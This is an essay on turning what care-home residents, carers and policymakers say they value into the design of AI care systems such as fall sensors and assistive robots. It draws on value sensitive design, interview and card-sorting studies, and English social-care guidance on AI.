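# Turning what people in care say they value into the design of AI systems

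## The task: building care systems around what people say they value

Designing care technology around stated values means asking the people who live, work or receive treatment in a care setting what matters to them, then building systems that behave accordingly. The second step is harder because a machine acts on something like a rule, a number or a written instruction, and people rarely talk in those terms. For example, if a woman tells an interviewer that she wants to keep her dignity, a programmer still has almost no idea when a sensor in her bedroom should send an alert.

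### Care settings and the machines in them

Care home residents live on site, with staff present day and night. People receiving home care stay in their own homes, often alone, and get help from relatives or visiting care workers. Hospitals treat patients for short periods. Rehabilitation services, in or outside hospitals, help people regain abilities after a stroke, an operation or a fracture. The setting matters to a designer mostly because it determines who can respond. A nurse on the ward can walk to a patient's bed, while someone living alone may depend on a daughter in another town.

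Much of the AI now entering these places monitors people for falls. According to Infor.pl's *AI aniołem stróżem seniora*, a Polish consumer guide, the World Health Organization attributes about 842,000 deaths in 2023 to falls, around 71 per cent of them among people aged 60 or over. The guide explains that the old SOS button works only if the person deliberately calls for help, while a wristband can raise the alarm by itself if its owner is wearing it and has charged it. Newer systems use cameras, radar, microphones or motion sensors in the room and don't require the person to do anything. Unlike the button, these systems don't let the person who has fallen choose whether anyone hears of it, unless a designer restores that choice.

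Providers have reasons to accept the trade. In Dorset, in the south of England, six care homes fitted bedrooms with sensors that detect sound and movement at night, including coughing and attempts to get out of bed, and alert staff. Aletihad's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يعزز الطمأنينة ويقلص المخاطر في دور الرعاية*, which relays a BBC report, cites local council figures showing that falls dropped by 49.2 per cent and ambulance call-outs by 63.7 per cent in five of the six homes. One resident who had fallen out of bed said a carer reached him within moments. The council's own figures for five homes are weak evidence for the size of the effect, but they help explain why a manager would want the sensors. Hospitals are buying similar systems. Emory, an American hospital group, extended AI fall alerts to five hospitals after a pilot in which falls reportedly decreased, according to Health Data Management's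 *Emory expanded AI fall alerts to five hospitals* (2026).

Activity monitoring is broader and detects changes in routine. In one district of Hefei, in eastern China, door sensors and smoke detectors cover the homes of more than 600 older people who live alone, most of them 80 or over. If a door has not moved for 24 hours, a community worker gets an alert on their phone. People's Daily Online's *From smart sensors to AI robots, technology transforming China's elderly care* (2026) describes a response that involves family members, community workers and community officials. A resident might welcome family members being involved but feel differently about officials.

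Other systems talk with people. Socially assistive robots help more through social interaction than through physical work. Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings*, report that in care homes these robots mostly lead games and singing, keep residents company and run mental exercises, though some also place video calls or monitor residents for safety. A voice assistant such as Amazon's Alexa can serve as a spoken alarm if its owner sets it up to call relatives or the emergency services, according to WTOP News' *Technology to Prevent Falls for Seniors* (2026). Chatbots hold longer conversations in text or speech. Decision-support systems give a nurse or doctor a recommendation, such as a score for a patient's risk of falling, and leave the action to them.

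### Values, and what people say alongside them

Friedman, Kahn and Borning, in *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, define a value as what "a person or group of people consider important in life". Their examples include friendship, clean air and morning tea. A value statement is then any spoken or written sentence in which someone says or implies what is important to them.

Interviewers usually hear values mixed with goals, needs and preferences. For example, a man recovering from a hip fracture wants to walk to the corner shop by Easter, which is a goal, a state he can reach and then cross off. He must have his blood thinner every evening, which is a need, something his health requires whether or not he cares about it. He would rather shower at night than in the morning, which is a preference, a ranking of the options in front of him. He may value independence, which would still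 matter to him after he reached the shop and would bear on situations that no interviewer thought to raise.

A designer who mixes these up and records the evening shower as the thing that matters will build a schedule. One who asks about the reason may learn that the only carer he trusts works evenings, and that the schedule becomes worthless when her shift changes. Friedman and her co-authors recommend asking "Why?" to find such reasons. They imagine an older person who dislikes a home video system. Asked why, she explains that she doesn't mind her family knowing that she has visitors, so that they don't worry, but she doesn't want them to know who the visitors are. Asked why again, she says she might have a new friend, and that this is none of the family's business. The first answer reveals a conflict between her family's wish to know that she is well and her wish to control what they learn.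 The second shows how much privacy from her family matters to her.

The definition is broad, and some later work narrows or questions it. The version used in *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) adds "a focus on ethics and morality". Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, points out that some people find it important to treat others differently because of race, gender or age, but that this does not make discrimination valuable. He concludes that designers cannot take stakeholders' values at face value, and suggests collective moral deliberation rather than leaving the decision to designers or their clients. The broad definition still seems right for listening, because an interviewer who filters out answers they consider unworthy will end up with their own values. Van de Poel's warning applies at the next step, when somebody proposes to build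 on what people said.

Values are too general to guide a design directly, so van de Poel translates them into norms, which state what people or systems should or should not do for the sake of a value in a given context. He then translates the norms into design requirements, which are properties of the system precise enough to check. He arranges the three levels in a values hierarchy and calls the movement down it specification. IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution*, guidance from a European project on digital farming, applies this method to autonomy. One norm is to refrain from steering users' decisions, and one requirement is to always show the available options. The guidance rightly describes these steps as translation rather than deduction, since nobody can derive "show all the options" from the word "autonomy". Someone has to add content at each step, and another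 competent person might have added something else.

A requirement written for engineers must be turned into a computable objective before a machine can use it to choose between actions. This objective can be a rule, a score or a written instruction.

### Value sensitive design

Value sensitive design, the best-known method for this work, came out of research on human-computer interaction. Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn developed it to account for human values throughout the design of a technology. Friedman, Hendry and Borning date its development from the mid-1990s, while van de Poel puts the beginning in the 1980s. Designers combine conceptual, empirical and technical investigations, going back and forth between them.

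An early project on web browsers shows how conceptual, technical and empirical investigations fit together. Friedman and her colleagues wanted browsers to respect informed consent when websites store cookies, the small files by which a site recognises a returning visitor. In their conceptual investigation, they drew on research ethics to define informed consent by five criteria: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and agreement. A technical investigation studies the technology itself, and here the team checked how well two browsers had met the criteria over five years from 1995. In 1999 the default was still to accept every cookie without telling the user. The team then redesigned Mozilla, the open-source version of Netscape Navigator, one of the two browsers, so that users could see cookies arrive and manage them on the spot. Empirical investigations study people, using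 any social science method, and the team's trials of the new design showed that people who face too many requests for consent grow numb and click through, even on the request that matters. The original criteria did not cover this, so the team added a sixth, minimal distraction.

The finding applies fairly directly to care. If a robot asks "Are you all right?" whenever someone sits down heavily, residents will learn to dismiss the question.

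Value sensitive design also requires designers to consider people other than the customer. Friedman and colleagues call people and organisations direct stakeholders if they interact with a system or its output, and indirect stakeholders if the system affects them in some other way. In their example, designers of computerised medical records considered insurers, hospitals, doctors and nurses but gave too little thought to patients, whose privacy was at stake. Read strictly, their definition would also make a resident an indirect stakeholder in the sensor on her own bedroom wall, since she never operates it. In care, it makes more sense to count anyone who uses a system or is served by it as a direct stakeholder. Zhong and Schmiedel made a similar distinction in their study of a robot meant to fetch nursing-home residents for therapy, treating residents, caregivers and therapists as direct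 stakeholders, and relatives and other staff as indirect ones.

Designers who consult more than one group should expect to hear different things. Zhong and Schmiedel summarise a study in which Kim and colleagues gave caregivers and medical staff a dilemma: an older person asks a robot to stop filming them in the bathroom, where it uses a camera to watch for falls. The medical staff worried about dignity and wanted the request honoured immediately. The caregivers thought they had to observe to do their job, even if this compromised dignity and autonomy somewhat. The researchers responded with software that analyses joint movement in the camera images, so that the robot need not store footage. This leaves open whether the robot may go on watching someone who has told it to stop.

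### A constructed case: the resident on the floor

The following case is invented. An older woman lives in a care home. A sensor in her room detects falls, and a small mobile robot can drive up to her, speak, listen, alert the carer on duty and phone someone outside the home. One evening she falls. She is awake and does not want help called.

The system's designer collected three statements before the home installed it. The resident said, "If I fall, ask me before you call anyone." A carer said, "If someone is on the floor, I need to know at once." The provider promises residents both choice and wellbeing in its written policy.

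The policy resembles real guidance. The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects care providers in England, expects them in *Independence, choice and control* to give people "choice and control over their own care, treatment and wellbeing". CQC pairs quality statements like this one with "I statements", which reflect what people have said matters to them. In one, the speaker is in control of planning her own care. The resident's sentence is such a plan, made in advance for a bad moment. CQC also expects services to respond to people's needs, views and wishes "in that moment", which could support the carer. *Our initial response to our public consultation* explains that CQC is now replacing these quality statements with lines of enquiry. CQC is keeping the I statements as a core part of its frameworks.

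The two requests don't establish a conflict between autonomy and safety. The carer asked to know, and the resident asked for a say before anyone is called. If by "anyone" the resident meant an ambulance or her son, a quiet alert to the carer would satisfy both women. If she meant the carer too, perhaps because she hates to be found on the floor, it would not. The two women might also agree on how much autonomy and safety matter, and differ only on what respecting them requires in the first minute after a fall.

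Turning the three sentences into robot behaviour takes roughly the following steps. The designer first decides which value lies behind the resident's sentence (judgement 1). Autonomy is the obvious candidate, but she may simply dread hospital. Next the designer settles what autonomy means in this home (judgement 2). Zhong and Schmiedel defined it for their interviewees as the ability to make independent decisions, and to plan and act towards one's own goals. A blow to the head can temporarily take that ability away. The designer then writes a norm, "the robot should ask the resident before it contacts anyone", and decides whether "anyone" includes the carer down the corridor (judgement 3). The carer's sentence and the promise of wellbeing suggest another norm, "staff should learn of every fall at once". Someone, preferably not the designer alone, must decide which norm gives way when the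 robot cannot satisfy both (judgement 4). To turn norms into requirements, an engineer decides how many seconds the robot waits for a reply and whether a groan counts as one (judgement 5). A programmer turns the requirements into a computable objective and chooses its form: a formal rule, a set of numerical weights or a written principle for a language model (judgement 6). Someone must also set the sensor's threshold, trading missed falls against false alarms (judgement 7). On the evening of the fall, the signal crosses that threshold, the robot drives over and asks whether it may fetch the carer, and the resident says no. The robot then follows the decision someone made about the two norms weeks earlier, without having seen her condition after this fall.

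## Value statements from interviews, card sorting and workshops

The designer in the fall case already had three value statements to work from. Someone had to get the resident to state hers, and asking her differently might well have produced a different statement. Getting people to state or reveal their values is called elicitation. Care researchers commonly do this through interviews, card selection, group discussion, and exercises in which people imagine technology that doesn't exist yet.

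### What each method yields

In a value-oriented semi-structured interview, the interviewer brings a list of questions but can depart from it to follow up an answer. She usually starts with a concrete task and asks what is important to the person during it, because few people could say much if asked directly about their values. A resident asked about help after a fall will often say how it should be done, for example "They should ask me first." The interviewer then asks why that matters, and may learn that the last ambulance crew wheeled the resident past the dining room in her nightdress. The result is a statement about a specific situation, in the resident's own words, with a reason. It may not name a value, in which case the researcher adds a word like "privacy" or "autonomy" later, and can choose the wrong one.

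Card selection starts with the value words. Each card names a value, usually with a short explanation, and the participant chooses the few that matter most in the situation and says why. She makes the link between situation and value herself, and because she has to leave out most of the cards, the researcher gets a rough ranking that conversation alone rarely gives. But she is choosing from someone else's vocabulary, so the resident in the nightdress might pick "autonomy" because none of the cards is about being seen.

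In a focus group, several people discuss the same question and react to one another. A carer who says she must know about every fall may have to defend this to a resident who disagrees, and the researcher hears where each would compromise. But the researcher hears only what people will say in front of others, and residents may be less frank about staff when a staff member is in the group.

In speculative workshops, people invent or criticise a future device. Vignettes, which are short fictional scenes, can serve the same purpose. People's answers are conditional, in the form "if the robot did this, I would want that". There may be no better way to ask about technology that hardly anyone has lived with, though nobody knows how well people predict their own reactions to having a machine in their bedroom.

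### A robot that fetches residents for therapy

Zhong and Schmiedel used interviews, cards and focus groups in a Swiss nursing home to find out which values should guide a robot that gets residents to therapy on time and saves staff the walk. They divided the robot's job into six tasks: receiving the assignment, finding the resident, reminding them of the appointment, guiding them to the therapy room, keeping in contact with them on the way and handing them over at the door. The 23 participants were five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders.

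Interviews lasted 30 to 45 minutes. For each task, the interviewer first asked what the participant considered important, both when staff do the job now and when the robot would do it. The participant then chose three of 14 cards for that task and gave reasons. With six tasks to cover, each got at most seven and a half minutes on average, including the open questions and the cards, so the interviewers can't have asked "why?" many times.

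The values on the cards were autonomy, calmness, empathy, competence, courtesy, curiosity, fairness, helpfulness, privacy, respect, responsibility, safety, trust and wellbeing. Zhong and Schmiedel took them from four existing sources, including the list used in value sensitive design and an international charter of values in healthcare. They merged near-duplicates, turning equality and freedom from bias into fairness, and dropped values they thought irrelevant to the robot, such as environmental sustainability.

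They also held two 90-minute focus groups. Five care staff, three therapists and a bystander discussed the benefits and difficulties they expected. Three residents, accompanied by a member of the care staff, watched a real robot demonstrate possible interactions and talked about which they preferred.

Participants chose every card at least once, and the analysis added eight values to the fourteen on the cards. A bystander brought up humour and a caregiver brought up mindfulness. The researchers inferred the other six (care, collaboration, efficiency, enjoyment, individuality and perceived control) from what people said. For example, interviewees who wanted the robot to use a resident's life story in small talk linked this to the curiosity card, and the researchers added individuality.

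Competence came up most often, followed by individuality, trust and safety, and autonomy came up noticeably less. Zhong and Schmiedel suspect that this has to do with the task they asked about, in which autonomy mattered mainly when a resident refused therapy, while safety mattered at every step. That seems right, and it is a good reason not to read the counts as a ranking of what people in care homes value. If the researchers had asked about a robot in the bathroom, privacy would presumably have come up more often.

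People meant different things by "trust", and those differences are useful to a designer. The trust card defined it as a firm conviction that a person or thing is reliable, and all the groups wanted the robot to be reliable enough to find the right resident and take them to the right room. Caregivers and therapists also wanted it to keep them informed, for instance when a resident felt unwell or refused to come. One resident, pointing at the trust card, explained trust as confidence that the robot would keep what it heard to itself. Another said, "I want to be able to trust the decision made by the robot", which is more about its judgement than its mechanical reliability. A robot that reports to the ward would earn the caregivers' trust but could lose that of the resident who wanted it to keep things private.

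Residents and relatives differed more predictably over respect. Residents associated respect with having their rights recognised, including the right to decide for themselves. Two of the three relatives thought the robot should politely show some authority, because otherwise residents might not follow it.

Views on privacy also differed within groups. One resident was content for the robot to knock and come in, while another wanted it to ask permission. Residents seemed willing to let it use information about their hobbies and former jobs to make conversation. All three relatives objected to its having information about the family. One bystander would have let the robot use what people had told it themselves, but not what somebody had loaded into it beforehand.

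Zhong and Schmiedel describe four conflicts, including one over residents who refuse therapy. All the groups agreed that the refusal should stand in the end, but everyone except the residents wanted the robot to try some persuasion first. One therapist said that staff always try at least twice and sense when another sentence or two might help, and she doubted that a robot could sense this. Privacy conflicts with personal small talk and with caregivers' wish for the robot to carry reports on residents' condition between the therapy room and the ward. For the reports, the researchers suggest that the robot ask for a resident's consent before telling staff that the resident is unwell.

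The conflict over walking back to the room alone is closest to the fall case. Some residents wanted to do this, but a caregiver objected that some of them can't judge the danger, and concluded, "In this case, safety comes first." Zhong and Schmiedel recommend that the robot negotiate, then let the resident go and notify staff. The compromise is sensible, but it is the researchers' own and contradicts what the caregiver said. "Autonomy" may also be the wrong label for what the residents valued. One was reluctant to tell a robot where to go, and another didn't want to burden it too much. Someone who worries about burdening a robot is perhaps being considerate, or hasn't understood that it doesn't tire, and might accept the escort once somebody explained this.

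Zhong and Schmiedel think earlier work on care robots had neglected two values, calmness and collaboration. People in every group wanted a calm robot, one that moves and answers slowly, does one thing at a time, gives residents time to get ready and notices whether they feel like talking. This was partly because a sudden fright can endanger a frail person. The researchers remark that calmness might not matter at all in a quiz game. Collaboration came from the staff, who expected to help the robot as well as be helped by it, for example by dressing a resident it had come to collect. The evidence for the two values differs in that the researchers had shown everybody a card with calmness on it, while collaboration came up without a card.

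### What a prepared deck adds and what it suppresses

Zhong and Schmiedel assembled their deck for one robot. *An instrument to facilitate value-driven conversations on surveillance technology* (van Gaans-Riteco, Stoop and colleagues, 2025) starts instead from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's general model of ten basic human values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Psychologists usually measure these values with questionnaires that ask people to rate statements. The Dutch team wanted something that nurses, managers and sensor suppliers could all talk about.

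Developing the value cards took the team longer than expected. In test conversations, they first showed people Schwartz's values arranged in a circle, as he draws them, but people had to absorb everything at once and the conversation became too directed. Separate cards, shown one at a time with a few explanatory sentences, worked better. The team wrote the cards in simple Dutch that they estimated 90 per cent of the population could understand. They revised seven cards after an expert on Schwartz's theory compared the wording with Schwartz's original meanings.

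They tried the cards in 34 interviews with people involved in surveillance technology for residents with dementia, recruited from three wards in two Dutch care organisations. The interviewer took a practical case, asked the participant to choose the three or four most important values and explain why, and also asked what was wrong with the cards. A nurse thought that "thinking for yourself and doing it yourself" sounded a bit selfish, so the team changed the title of the self-direction card. Another participant pointed out that technology can't prevent a fall, only signal one, so the team rewrote the security card. When a board director doubted that new things make life more beautiful, they left the card unchanged because they took this as his opinion of the value, not a fault in the wording. All the changes came out of the first nine interviews, so those participants chose from slightly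 different cards than the other 25.

The nurse who objected might have passed over self-direction because she doesn't care much about it or because the sentence made it sound unattractive, and a researcher who only counted choices could not have told which. van Gaans-Riteco and colleagues report that the cards helped people reflect and brought up issues that ordinary conversation misses. The participants' comments support the first claim, but the second would need a comparison with people interviewed without cards, which the study didn't include. The values people chose are left to a later article, so the study is evidence that people can work with such cards but does not yet show what matters to them.

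A card deck mainly gives people vocabulary. A care assistant who has never had to talk about values gets words for something that bothers her. Because everyone sees the same cards, the researcher can also distinguish a value that people considered and passed over from one that never occurred to them.

The losses are harder to notice because the results don't show which values had no card. Dignity is on neither list. A woman who told an interviewer that she wanted to keep her dignity would have to choose "respect" from the Swiss deck and whatever came closest from the Dutch one. Privacy isn't one of Schwartz's ten values either, which is a problem when discussing cameras, although a skilled interviewer can bring it up under self-direction or security. A participant who must choose three values for a robot's task also has no card for not wanting the robot. One of the Swiss residents didn't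 want to deal with the robot every day, and she could say so because the interview included more than cards.

Asking open questions before showing the cards, as Zhong and Schmiedel did, is a simple protection against some of this, because a researcher who starts with the cards can't find out what people would have said without them. It doesn't remove the list's influence altogether, because they also used the list as a guide when they looked for values in the open answers. They still found eight values that were not on it.

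### Imagining devices that don't exist

Singh and Martin-Hammond (2026) ran eight workshops in the United States from January to April 2024 for *Exploring Expectations, Ethical Dimensions, and Values for Voice-Enabled AI Assistants*. Four were for older adults who receive care from family or friends, and four were for unpaid caregivers. Each lasted 60 to 90 minutes. Three older adults and six caregivers took part, and four of the caregivers also considered themselves older adults. Seven of the nine participants attended all four workshops in their series, while one caregiver attended three and another attended two.

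The first session was about the participants' experience of care. In the second and third, they ranked ideas using cards, acted out scenes and designed voice assistants that might help. In the fourth, the researchers asked them to criticise their own designs on privacy, transparency, trust, autonomy and similar headings from the AI ethics literature.

Some of the most telling statements came while people were designing, before anyone had shown them the headings. A daughter who had cared for her mother recalled that their mornings had turned into a list of demands. She wanted the assistant to record her mother's requests so that they could start the day with "good morning, I love you" and she could listen to the list afterwards. Standard lists of AI principles don't include helping someone remain a daughter while she is also a caregiver. An older participant preferred a small device without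 a camera, asking, "Am I dressed or whatever?" The caregivers made persuading older people to accept help one of their priorities, and one imagined the voice of Harrison Ford recommending adult diapers. Another caregiver, herself an older adult, replied that at her age a diaper is a diaper. Persuasion wasn't among the older adults' own priorities.

Singh and Martin-Hammond sorted the tidier material from the fourth session by a published scheme of eleven ethical dimensions and found seven of them in the discussions. Dignity was among the four they did not report, even though people had talked about diapers and being seen undressed, so using the scheme probably hid something. Participants also insisted that affordability was an ethical matter. An older woman described how her smart speaker had offered her a quiz game and then told her it would cost $7.95 a month after a free week. The researchers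 placed this under justice and fairness, while noting that the scheme doesn't mention cost.

Vetter, Dobrosovestnova and colleagues (2024), in *From care practices to speculative vignettes*, used fiction at a different point. They first shadowed seven care workers in Austria for four to eight hours each, then interviewed six, three from a care home and three who visit people in their own homes. Because the care workers kept answering that good care depends on who is receiving it, the researchers added three card workshops, where one resident and one care worker talked together. Ten people took part in all, including two care workers who did both an interview and a workshop.

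The researchers used these conversations to develop themes such as the trust that grows out of routine, and the negotiation between care workers, residents and relatives over how to do things. They then wrote six vignettes about robots in a care home, set over a single day. In one, a robot announces that a pain assessment is due for Mrs M's arthritic fingers. The question is appropriate and on time, but it upsets Mrs M, who hates the subject. The care worker, Nadine, knows this and sees Mrs M's face change, so she skips the assessment and suggests some hand exercises, which Mrs M agrees to do.

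A designer can learn a good deal from the scene, but the researchers wrote it, so it isn't a value statement by a resident or a care worker. They present the vignettes as a way to open discussion. Mrs M is fictional, so a project team can't quote her as evidence of what residents want. Reading the vignettes to residents and staff and recording their replies would produce new value statements. They would find "Would you have skipped it?" much easier to answer than "How do you weigh wellbeing against autonomy?"

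### Slogans, complaints and habits

The definition of a value statement is loose enough to include some sentences that barely help a designer. One of Zhong and Schmiedel's caregivers said, "The safety of the residents is the top priority for the care team". Hardly anyone in a nursing home would disagree, so the sentence doesn't help a designer choose between two designs. The same caregiver also said that safety should come first when a resident who can't judge the danger wants to walk back alone. People can disagree with this statement because it names what the resident loses. An interviewer who hears a slogan should ask for a case in which following it requires giving something up. If the slogan still holds in that case, it has become a usable statement. Otherwise, it is still worth recording as a fact about how the team talks.

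Complaints are usually more informative, though it can be hard to tell whose value they express. *Misalignments of values and preferences* (Tian, Wangmo and Savulescu, 2025) reanalysed interviews with 27 older people and 23 professional carers in Switzerland. One carer complained of residents who press the call button every five or ten minutes to have their back scratched or a glass passed to them. She may be concerned about fairness to the residents who have to wait, her own wellbeing when she is exhausted, or responsible use of what she sees as an emergency button. Each concern suggests a different change to the system. Another carer, who also admitted that the ringing can be annoying, guessed that the person calling may be frightened or lonely and want someone there. An engineer who took only the complaint would reduce the number of calls, which could well make a lonely resident worse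 off.

People also act on values without naming them. One home-care worker in the study by Vetter and colleagues said that when a visit is nearly over and she still has notes to write, she closes the visit in the app and writes them in her travel time. The software bills in quarters of an hour, so it would charge the client for fifteen minutes if she stayed five more. She doesn't mention fairness, and the researchers discuss the episode as an example of how software restricts flexible work. Her habit might show fairness, but it could just as well show loyalty to clients or an employee's sense of what is reasonable. It becomes a value statement when someone puts it into words, and the care worker has the best claim to do that. An interviewer could ask her why she doesn't let the client pay.

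We know about this habit because she talked about it. Other habits never come up in interviews, which is a reason to watch people work. Vetter and colleagues did so, but they used their notes to prepare for the interviews and vignettes and didn't analyse them as data.

### Reading wishes from behaviour

All of these methods are demanding for people with advanced dementia. Van Gaans-Riteco and colleagues found their cards too difficult for residents with moderate to severe dementia, who have trouble concentrating and taking in information. They held simpler conversations with four residents, using questions derived from the cards, and did not ask them to comment on the cards themselves. In Austria, the care home chose residents for the workshops partly by their scores on a standard cognitive test, because the researchers had not designed the exercise for people with moderate or severe dementia.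 In both countries, therefore, the residents whom surveillance technology most often concerns had the least influence on the discussion about it.

Care workers infer these residents' wishes from their behaviour every day. Those who spoke to Vetter and colleagues described watching faces and learning over months what each person likes. They value fixed routines partly because a routine worked out with a resident while she could still speak preserves some of what she wanted. But when they know nothing about a resident, one said, "then we do what we suspect is best, but maybe that is not right". If a woman with dementia refuses to eat, a care worker may still coax her to take a spoonful or two. This may override her wishes or serve them, depending on why she refused, which she can't explain.

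A carer in the study by Tian and colleagues described pressure mats that raise an alarm when a resident gets out of bed at night. She said that residents who don't want the mat avoid it by climbing out over the foot of the bed, which she called "very acrobatic". These residents may want to keep a carer from rushing in, avoid waking anyone, get to the toilet without a fuss, or just avoid an unfamiliar object on the floor, so the behaviour alone doesn't show that they value autonomy. The only account available is the carer's interpretation, not the residents' own explanation.

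It seems best to record what happened, who interpreted it and what else it might mean, separately from anything the resident has said. "He climbed round the mat on four nights" is an observation. "He doesn't want staff to come" is a carer's guess, which someone can test by moving the mat or having a carer he likes answer the alarm. "He values independence" is a much larger inference, from a few nights to a lasting concern. Earlier statements, if there are any, can help, as can several carers reaching the same interpretation independently.

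Relatives are the usual alternative, but care workers told Vetter and colleagues that relatives' ideas often differ from what the client wants, and that their knowledge may be out of date. In the last of the vignettes, a robot tells a care worker that it is nearly Mrs O's preferred bedtime. Mrs O has advanced dementia. Her children gave contradictory times on a form about her habits, and the software averaged them. One of the children may have been right, but the staff can't tell that they disagreed. A designer needs to keep each relative's answers separate, however much authority the designer gives them.

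### What such small samples can show

One person is enough to show that a value can have a particular meaning. When a resident explained trust as confidentiality, Zhong and Schmiedel learned that a robot designed only for reliability could fail somebody's idea of trust. Small studies are well suited to finding meanings, reasons and conflicts that a designer hadn't thought of, and long conversations are better for this than short ones. Vetter and colleagues defend their sample of ten on these grounds. They looked for rich accounts from varied people and do not claim that the findings generalise, but they acknowledge that care workers shaped the results more than residents did.

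Such samples can't show how common a view is. If one resident in ten has a particular concern, five residents chosen at random would all lack it 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59), and the researchers would not hear of it. With 23 residents the figure falls to about 9 per cent, but only five of Zhong and Schmiedel's 23 participants were residents. Agreement within a small group is also weak evidence that a view is widely shared. All three relatives objected to the robot knowing about the family, but if relatives in general were evenly split, three chosen at random would all object one time in eight.

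This arithmetic is optimistic, because none of these researchers picked people at random. Zhong and Schmiedel recruited most of their participants through a contact person at the home. Singh and Martin-Hammond accepted only people who used voice assistants or might want to, so the workshops excluded anyone who would refuse one outright. They report that the same themes kept recurring, which researchers often take as a sign that they have heard enough. Here, that may hold only for people already interested in the technology.

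Comparisons between groups also need caution. Tian and colleagues found older people who wanted fewer alerts than carers would like, and others who welcomed more monitoring than some carers thought meaningful. One woman in her nineties, living alone, had accepted that she might fall. A nursing-home resident said she had a bad reputation because she never rang the bell. She thought people should first take responsibility for themselves. But the researchers interviewed older people and carers separately and did not match residents with their own carers, so they say they can't tell whether any particular resident and carer disagreed.

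For the fall case, these studies can suggest further questions to ask the resident, such as whether the robot may tell staff what she says to it. She has to answer them herself, because even many interviews with Swiss or Dutch participants can't establish what she wants.

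## Value statements in policy documents

A policy statement is a value statement that an organisation, a profession or a government has adopted, such as the provider's written promise of both choice and wellbeing in the fall case. These texts are a convenient place to start because they are public and nobody has to recruit participants.

The policy names two values but doesn't describe a situation in which they apply. The interview had roughly the opposite fault, since the resident who said "ask me before you call anyone" described a situation and left the researcher to infer the value. An interviewer could go back and ask her why, but a committee may have negotiated the policy's wording, with each member perhaps accepting it for a different reason. The policy still has authority, because staff are supposed to follow it and families can hold the home to it. Like most policies, it lists its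 values without ranking them.

### The Oxford collaboration

English social care had no official guidance on generative AI when care staff began using chatbots to draft care plans and meeting notes. On 1 February 2024, representatives of thirty organisations and individuals from the sector met at the University of Oxford to discuss the benefits and risks. The university's Institute for Ethics in AI published their statement, and care providers and their associations, charities, professional bodies and technology companies endorsed it. The statement names autonomy, person-centredness and wellbeing among the values underlying good care. The signatories planned to write a shared framework by the autumn with people who receive care, family carers and care workers. Caroline Emmer De Albuquerque Green, who convened the meeting, said in a news story carried by AOL that the group wanted guidelines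 that the Department of Health and Social Care could enforce.

The Care Workers' Charity's *Careworkers' guidance and statement of expectations on the responsible use of AI* (2024) came out of a separate meeting of frontline care workers from England, Wales and Scotland at Oxford in May 2024. The workers first describe their job: whole days without a break, unpaid training, and professional opinions that nobody listens to. They say employers should write policies on whether, when and how staff may use AI, train everybody, and supply work devices so that nobody has to use their own phone. Developers should involve care workers in making products, pay them for it, and be open about what a product can't do. Councils should balance spending on AI with spending on care workers' pay and training, and inspectors should learn about AI themselves. Most of these expectations are assigned to a particular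 group, which makes the statement easier to design from than a list of values.

Over the following year the collaboration grew to more than 70 organisations and people, according to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *The responsible use of Generative AI in adult social care*, a 2025 white paper by the collaboration's leaders. Technology companies could sit on the steering group only on special terms, so that none gained an unfair commercial advantage. Emmer De Albuquerque Green (2026), in *Attentiveness in Long-Term Care AI*, describes how the participants wrote the text. Working groups met three to five times each, starting from people's own experiences of care and AI and leaving definitions for later. Each group chose something of its own to publish. The technology suppliers, for example, wrote a pledge. An overarching group then checked that the combined document still contained what the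 working groups had said. Finally, more than 50 participants met in person to debate and settle the definition and the guidance.

Under the definition, the use of AI is responsible if it "supports and does not undermine, harm or unfairly breach fundamental values of care". Examples of these values are human rights, independence, choice and control, dignity, equality, and wellbeing. The white paper calls this a value-led approach. The work started from what care can do for people and only then considered how AI might support or endanger it. A project that starts from staff shortages will tend to look for ways to save labour instead.

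The guidance is written as "I" and "we" statements, much like CQC's. Care Talk's *A Call to Action on the responsible use of AI*, a report on the launch in March 2025, explains that the statements describe what good looks like and don't necessarily match anyone's current experience. People who receive or provide care can use the "I" statements to check whether others are using a technology responsibly. Providers and developers are supposed to check whether the "we" statements describe how they work. The principles behind the statements cover eleven areas, including data privacy, human contact, training and bias. Some principles are fairly concrete. For example, people should be able to make informed choices about the AI they use or are subject to, and developers should respond to users' feedback by improving the system or reducing its risks.

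Neither the definition nor the white paper's commentary ranks the six values or gives a procedure for resolving conflicts between them. The only word that bears on conflict is "unfairly". It implies that a system may sometimes breach a value fairly, which seems unavoidable with six values to satisfy, but the white paper gives no test of fairness. Emmer De Albuquerque Green's 2026 account restates the definition without this word, which changes the result for the robot in the fall case. If the robot calls the carer after the resident has said no, it breaches her choice and so fails the restated definition. It could still pass the original if someone can show that the breach was fair.

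The participants published a list of tensions they hadn't resolved, mostly about money, mistrust between people who receive care and the institutions around them, and whether co-production (writing a text together as equals) would become an empty phrase. A conflict of values did come up at the launch, over personal data. *The AI in Social Care Summit 2025* (Rivers, 2025) reports that Kate Hamblin, who directs a care research centre, argued that opaque and biased use of data undermines people's ability to give meaningful consent. John Boyle, who co-wrote the white paper, replied that personalised care needs more personal data and that the benefits justify the risks. Both could sign the definition, since it mentions choice and wellbeing but leaves readers to decide how to weigh one against the other.

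### What became of it in 2026

The collaborators had asked governments and regulators for clear and enforceable guidelines. England got several documents in 2026, most of them softer than that. VODG, an association of disability charities, dates CQC's first formal statement on AI to 21 May and summarises its message as "existing regulation already applies". CQC's *Artificial intelligence in health and social care* also explains that the regulator does not assess or approve particular technologies. A home that buys a fall sensor therefore can't cite CQC approval of the product, but it still answers to CQC for the care it gives with the sensor.

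On 29 September the Department of Health and Social Care published *Using AI in adult social care* (2026), which updates earlier guidance for providers. Its summary credits the Oxford project and links to the co-produced guidance. The Institute for Ethics in AI welcomed this in October and described the project's outputs as part of the official guidance. The link gives the Oxford text more readers and some official standing, but it doesn't oblige providers to do what the "we" statements describe.

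The department's own text also describes AI differently from the guidance it recommends. It explains how acoustic monitors can spare residents frequent checks at night, and says that AI-backed sensors can "think independently", much like a human. The care workers had warned their colleagues that a chatbot is only an algorithm with no understanding of the world. Sensors and chatbots are different products, but a designer who treats the official page and the guidance as a single position will overlook this difference.

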